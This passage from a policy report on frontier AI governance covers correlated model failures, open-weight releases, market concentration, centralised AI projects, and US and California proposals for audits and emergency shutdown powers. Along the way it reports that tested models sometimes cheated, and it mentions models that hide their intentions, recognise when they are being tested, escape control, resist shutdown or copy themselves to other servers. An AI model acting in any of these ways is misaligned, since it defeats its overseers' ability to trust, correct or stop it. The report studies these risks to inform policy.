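Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that their language model ranks highest. Even when employers picked their models at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰). This is evidence about societal risk, though some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable for the job, so the difference may not all be unfair.

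Studies since then have found much the same on other tasks:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often went against it.
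- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.
- *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a model from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

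*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests that a different company name is weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same earlier models and judge their work by the same tests. Nogueira and colleagues cite a similar problem among human programmers. In a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separate teams wrote programs from the same instructions, and the programs often failed on the same inputs.

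Combining different models still helps. In the programming study, groups of programs from the same model achieved less than 30 percent of the possible improvement, compared with about 44 percent for mixed groups of five. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between five models' results on everyday calculations. If two models each miss 10 percent of dangers and their misses are that correlated, both miss a danger 4.4 to 6.9 percent of the time. That is much worse than the 1 percent expected from independent models but better than the 10 percent that one model misses alone.

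Developers can choose pairs of models that share fewer mistakes by measuring how much the models' answers differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a file-compression program to compare patterns in text written by 38 models. If compressing two models' answers together saves a lot of space compared with compressing them separately, the answers share many patterns. Models with less in common by this measure also shared fewer mistakes on ten unrelated tests. Shared errors beyond those expected by chance were about half as common among the most different pairs as among the most similar. Comparing only the meaning of the answers did not reveal this difference.

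All of these tests have correct answers that researchers can look up. They don't show whether models from different developers would share a more dangerous fault, such as hiding their intentions from the people overseeing them. AISI found that all five leading models it tested sometimes cheated, which is a reason not to assume that such faults would be independent.

### Models that anyone can download

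Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run, modify and build products on these open-weight models. This is a cheap way to increase the number of developers. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, says open-source development lowers the cost of entry, pushes down prices and makes customers less dependent on a few suppliers. Outside researchers can also study an open-weight model without its developer's permission, which they can rarely do with other frontier models.

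But a developer cannot take back copies that other people have already downloaded. The European Commission could order a company to withdraw an open-weight model, but copies would remain on private computers around the world. Users can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. If a model turns out to be much better at helping someone make a pathogen than its tests suggested, the developer cannot fix every copy.

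Fears about publishing weights have sometimes been exaggerated. Altman writes that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, was misplaced in retrospect. That is a good reason to be sceptical of vague warnings, but it is weak evidence about far more capable models. If a company is too cautious, it can publish the weights later, but it can't reverse a release that was a mistake.

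Gan finds that openness could end the race. If every developer immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the speed they would choose under a common rule. Publishing weights is a much weaker step, because a company can release a finished model and keep its methods and its next model secret. Gan also notes that foreign rivals would learn from the published findings. The catastrophe in Gan's model of the race is a loss of control over AI, so the result does not account for criminals or terrorists misusing published AI models.

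Open weights may also increase the number of companies without making their models fail independently, because start-ups that adapt the same model are likely to inherit many of its faults. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, models with the same basic design agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than other pairs, after accounting for factors such as accuracy. Some of these start-ups would also be below the revenue thresholds in state law, so they would have fewer duties to report what went wrong.

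### How concentrated is the industry?

The OECD counted 9 companies developing language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over about three years, the number offering the best performance available at some price rose from 2 to 8. Companies usually hold that position for only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

By this measure, the market is becoming more competitive. The OECD still calls it highly oligopolistic, because entry is so expensive that a few firms dominate. A cheap model can also be one of the best at its price without being among the most capable, so there may be fewer than eight serious competitors in the race to build the most capable models, which matters most for catastrophic risk. The frequent changes of leader suggest that those competitors are close in capability, which is the dangerous situation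 in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The industry is much more concentrated further up the supply chain. In 2023, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train most models, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market. Dozens of developers could therefore be affected by the same chip fault or cloud provider failure, even if their models were completely different. Investment is concentrated too. The L.A. Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

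Lawyers and economists disagree about what governments should do about market power in AI. *AI Is Not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), a law review article, argues that the industry is highly innovative despite having few companies, and that trying to break up market power could raise prices and reduce quality in the long run. The OECD worries more about companies that control several stages of production, such as cloud computing, models and the products built on them, because they can favour their own services. Both arguments mainly concern prices and innovation. A competition authority that judges a merger only by its effect on customers could overlook whether the merger would slow a dangerous race or give one company too much power.

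### One national or international project

Some researchers want to end the race between AI developers by merging them into a single project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes companies that want to slow down, or say they do, but fear that their rivals would overtake them. A single international project could decide how much to spend on safety without this pressure, and the signatory countries could impose further limits on it. Everyone else would remain under restrictions, because otherwise the race would restart outside the project.

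If safety research went badly, a central project could also halt development much more easily than a company with several close rivals could. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that such a project measure how hard it is to make very capable AI safe, and stop if it is not on course to solve the problem in time.

A national project would need less diplomacy than an international one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the US government could bring developers together to extend its lead over other countries, which would give it more time to work on safety. But the government would have to spend that time on safety instead of trying to extend its lead further. Other countries might also see the project as a threat and speed up their own work, turning a race between companies into one between states. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)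 argues that self-interest could lead rival countries to agree to a moratorium instead.

The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power, which is what supporters of many developers fear. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* acknowledges that an international project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful compared with any one of its member states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a national project has less legitimacy, because one country would be making decisions that affect everyone. It criticizes private companies on similar grounds and proposes a partnership between companies and a group of allied countries led by the United States.

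If the managers of a single project misjudged a danger, there would also be no rival with the knowledge to contradict them. A government that ran the project might be reluctant to let outsiders inspect it. Secrecy for national security would make these problems worse.

Governments could instead set up a cautious public developer alongside the private ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this could improve safety in some circumstances by encouraging private competitors to be more careful, and the University of Chicago reports that Switzerland is pursuing a similar approach. The public developer would need enough money and computing power to stay close to the leading companies, and ministers would have to resist pushing it to beat them.

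## Are disclosure and inspection enough without the power to stop a project?

A report or an audit can show that a model is dangerous, but someone still has to stop the developer from using it. The European Commission can order a model off the European market. In the United States, Congress and California are considering similar powers. Even people who take catastrophic risk seriously disagree about whether officials should have them.

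### The case for disclosure first

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. He argues that transparency also lets a state hold developers to their own safety promises.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes a similar case, preferring rules based on demonstrated risks over hypothetical ones. But it warns that the summaries developers send the state could become routine paperwork, and that the law's computing threshold will go out of date. If the computing power a model needs halves every 16 months, a model that takes just over 10^26 operations today would take about a quarter of that in 32 months, and the law would no longer cover it.

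Disclosure can also be a first step. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure officials learn enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and builds its own successors.

### The case for leaving safety to the companies

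President Trump wants to speed up AI development because of competition from China, and he called September's appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes that Trump's administration has mostly favoured voluntary safeguards such as the September accord.

Bronwyn Howell (2026) says in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* that AI leaders should look for their own solutions instead of passing the problem to politicians. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) adds that managing risks in the industries that use AI is just as important as regulating frontier models. A health regulator could stop a hospital from using a faulty diagnostic tool, but it would have no reason to inspect an unreleased prototype inside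 OpenAI.

Competition with China is a better argument against a long pause than against a duty to report incidents, because reporting takes little time away from research. The argument also depends on companies being able to restrain themselves while they compete. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over a decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A company with commitments that large would find it hard to stop selling its best model.

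### The case that disclosure is too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued in November 2025 that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal law. California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises, so it depends on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions, and may catch only "fairly egregious cases".

ARI's most serious criticism of SB 53 is that the law does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they discover in a model already in use. ARI preferred an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

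Some developers also want stronger rules. In June 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He wants mandatory tests and audits, and he wants the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

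### Licences, emergency orders and pacing

Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a model stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it is safe. With an emergency order, officials need enough evidence of danger before they can act, so a model whose safety is uncertain stays in use.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting under predictable rules that treat companies equally. Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, objects that frontier AI poses too many kinds of risk for one licensing body to understand, and that such a body would hold too much power over a technology the whole economy uses. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and now works at OpenAI, wants private organisations to verify safety claims instead. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts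 a role for private assessors, but only if the government approves them and can always step in when they fail.

A third option is for developers to slow down together. On September 4, 2026, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework. Third parties would verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not want the framework to replace government action.

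A pact would not bind a company that refused to sign. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so companies might want a government's approval first. The White House accord has no penalties, so it cannot enforce an agreed pace.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes what pacing might involve. Governments would decide in advance at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, especially if governments regulated badly. They therefore recommend preparations that would be useful anyway, such as giving officials a better view of how far companies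 have automated their research.

### Federal bills and state laws

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and, every six months, hire licensed auditors who would have full access to their records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

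The auditors would judge whether a company's safeguards were adequate, not just whether it followed its own plan. But the draft did not require a company to follow their recommendations, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which does include a power to stop a project. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it and several rival proposals. None of the proposals in the table had become law by early December.

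| Proposal | How it could stop or delay AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Auditors could recommend changes but not compel them | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown when AI causes certain catastrophic incidents | Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for it |
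| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development would pause until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in both houses |
| California's recommendations | The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build AI | Needs legislation |

The main dispute over the Great American AI Act was about state regulation. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, though not how people use them. One supporter, Representative Erin Houchin, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would make the country fall behind China, while ARI and the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, opposed restricting the states (MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Some safety advocates thought a federal system of audits was worth accepting this restriction, but others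 did not want to limit the only governments that had passed frontier safety laws.

Earlier attempts to override state AI laws had mostly failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission said in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC says neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

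The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stronger state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). Someone would still have to decide which law is stronger when, for example, one requires faster incident reports and the other requires more detailed ones.

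The tech trade group CCIA wants a single national rule and estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions.

Obernolte hopes to pass a bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 (Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In the new Congress, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from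 AI disaster*, thinks incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches might win that many votes, but rules strong enough to slow the AI race probably would not.

### California's recommendations

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. After the hacking incidents in summer 2026, he asked state agencies and four outside experts to reconsider both ideas, and he released their recommendations on November 18, 2026.

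The state would set minimum safety standards and license auditors, who would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state would also consider assigning the auditors itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

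Developers would remain responsible for containing their own models. They would prepare plans with their cloud providers to halt training, disable agents and cut off access, and independent experts would test whether a model could resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers (Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*). The state would step in if a developer failed or refused to act.

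UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, to issue an order, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift it once the danger had passed, and investigate what went wrong.

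The state could also cap the use of AI to design better AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination or job losses, though the experts argue that licensed auditors could later test for other harms. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

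### How much warning will there be?

People who want to begin with disclosure expect problems to become visible while there is still time to legislate. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, because it alarmed politicians without killing anyone. But more than four months after OpenAI announced its role, neither Congress nor California had given officials a new power to stop such a test. Fist and colleagues report that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double about every five months, so those capabilities may have nearly doubled in that time.

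Automated AI research could leave even less time. Wiblin thinks companies may be able to fully automate it as soon as 2027. Fist and colleagues agree that there is evidence of rapid progress towards this, but find it less clear how much automation would speed up AI or whether it would cause severe harm. Wiblin also expects that only another shocking incident will change Trump's mind or win enough votes to override him. Anyone whose plan depends on such an incident is assuming that it will be small enough to recover from.

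Officials also need warning of a danger to use a power to stop a project. As far as is publicly known, no official knew of the early signs before the Hugging Face attack, so nobody outside OpenAI could have ordered a halt. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) therefore wants mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents and a government able to respond to be in place before the next major incident.

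### Can officials judge whether a model is safe?

The US government has already stopped a frontier model, despite its preference for voluntary rules. In mid-June 2026, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newly released Fable model because of security fears. The controls applied only to non-Americans, but Anthropic decided it could comply only by blocking everyone, according to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic changed the model's safeguards. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks.

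Third Way complains that the administration never explained its decision on Fable or said which changes had made the model safe. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball writes that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Officials had fired the new head of the federal AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and the centre's staff were reportedly under orders to stop work for much of the crisis.

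This episode shows that a government can stop a model quickly even without a law made for that purpose. It is weaker evidence that officials cannot judge safety, because the officials involved had no published standard and few experts. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that the government should review dangerous models before release, but proposes that it publish the capabilities that trigger a review and keep only the detailed tests secret, as export rules for computer hardware have done for decades.

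More staff would not solve the scientific problem that models can recognise when they are being tested. Regulators also need computing power to repeat developers' experiments, as Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas points out in *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for approval before release than for an emergency order, because approval requires someone to conclude that a model is safe enough. An official does not need a complete theory of AI safety to establish that an agent has escaped and its developer cannot switch it off. But an emergency power would do little about a model that hides its intentions until it can cause serious harm.

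### Can the harm be undone?

The main argument for acting in advance is that nobody can compensate the victims of a catastrophe that kills most people, whereas a court can order a company to compensate someone its hiring software rejected unfairly, even if money does not fully repair the damage. The Common Dreams article applies this argument to company law, which limits shareholders' losses on the assumption that the company can pay for the harm it does.

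Stopping a model by mistake can also do harm, since it might have helped doctors or repaired insecure software. If a month's delay cost society $2 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay would have to lower the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. People who disagree about the power to stop projects often disagree about whether a delay would lower the risk by that much, which depends partly on what other developers do.

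Mint argues that a permanent block would not work because China's best models are only months behind and most are open-weight. It also warns that holding back several generations of models could give great power to the few people with access and cause chaos when everyone else got them. These are good objections to a ban by one country, but a short delay can still help. Anthropic held back Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase joined an effort to fix the weaknesses Mythos had found.

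According to California's recommendations, the state would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers, so a power to stop AI has to apply before release. Requiring approval for release would not be enough, because it would miss models never meant for the public, such as the prototype that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover development and internal use as well as release, and California wants developers to be able to halt training.
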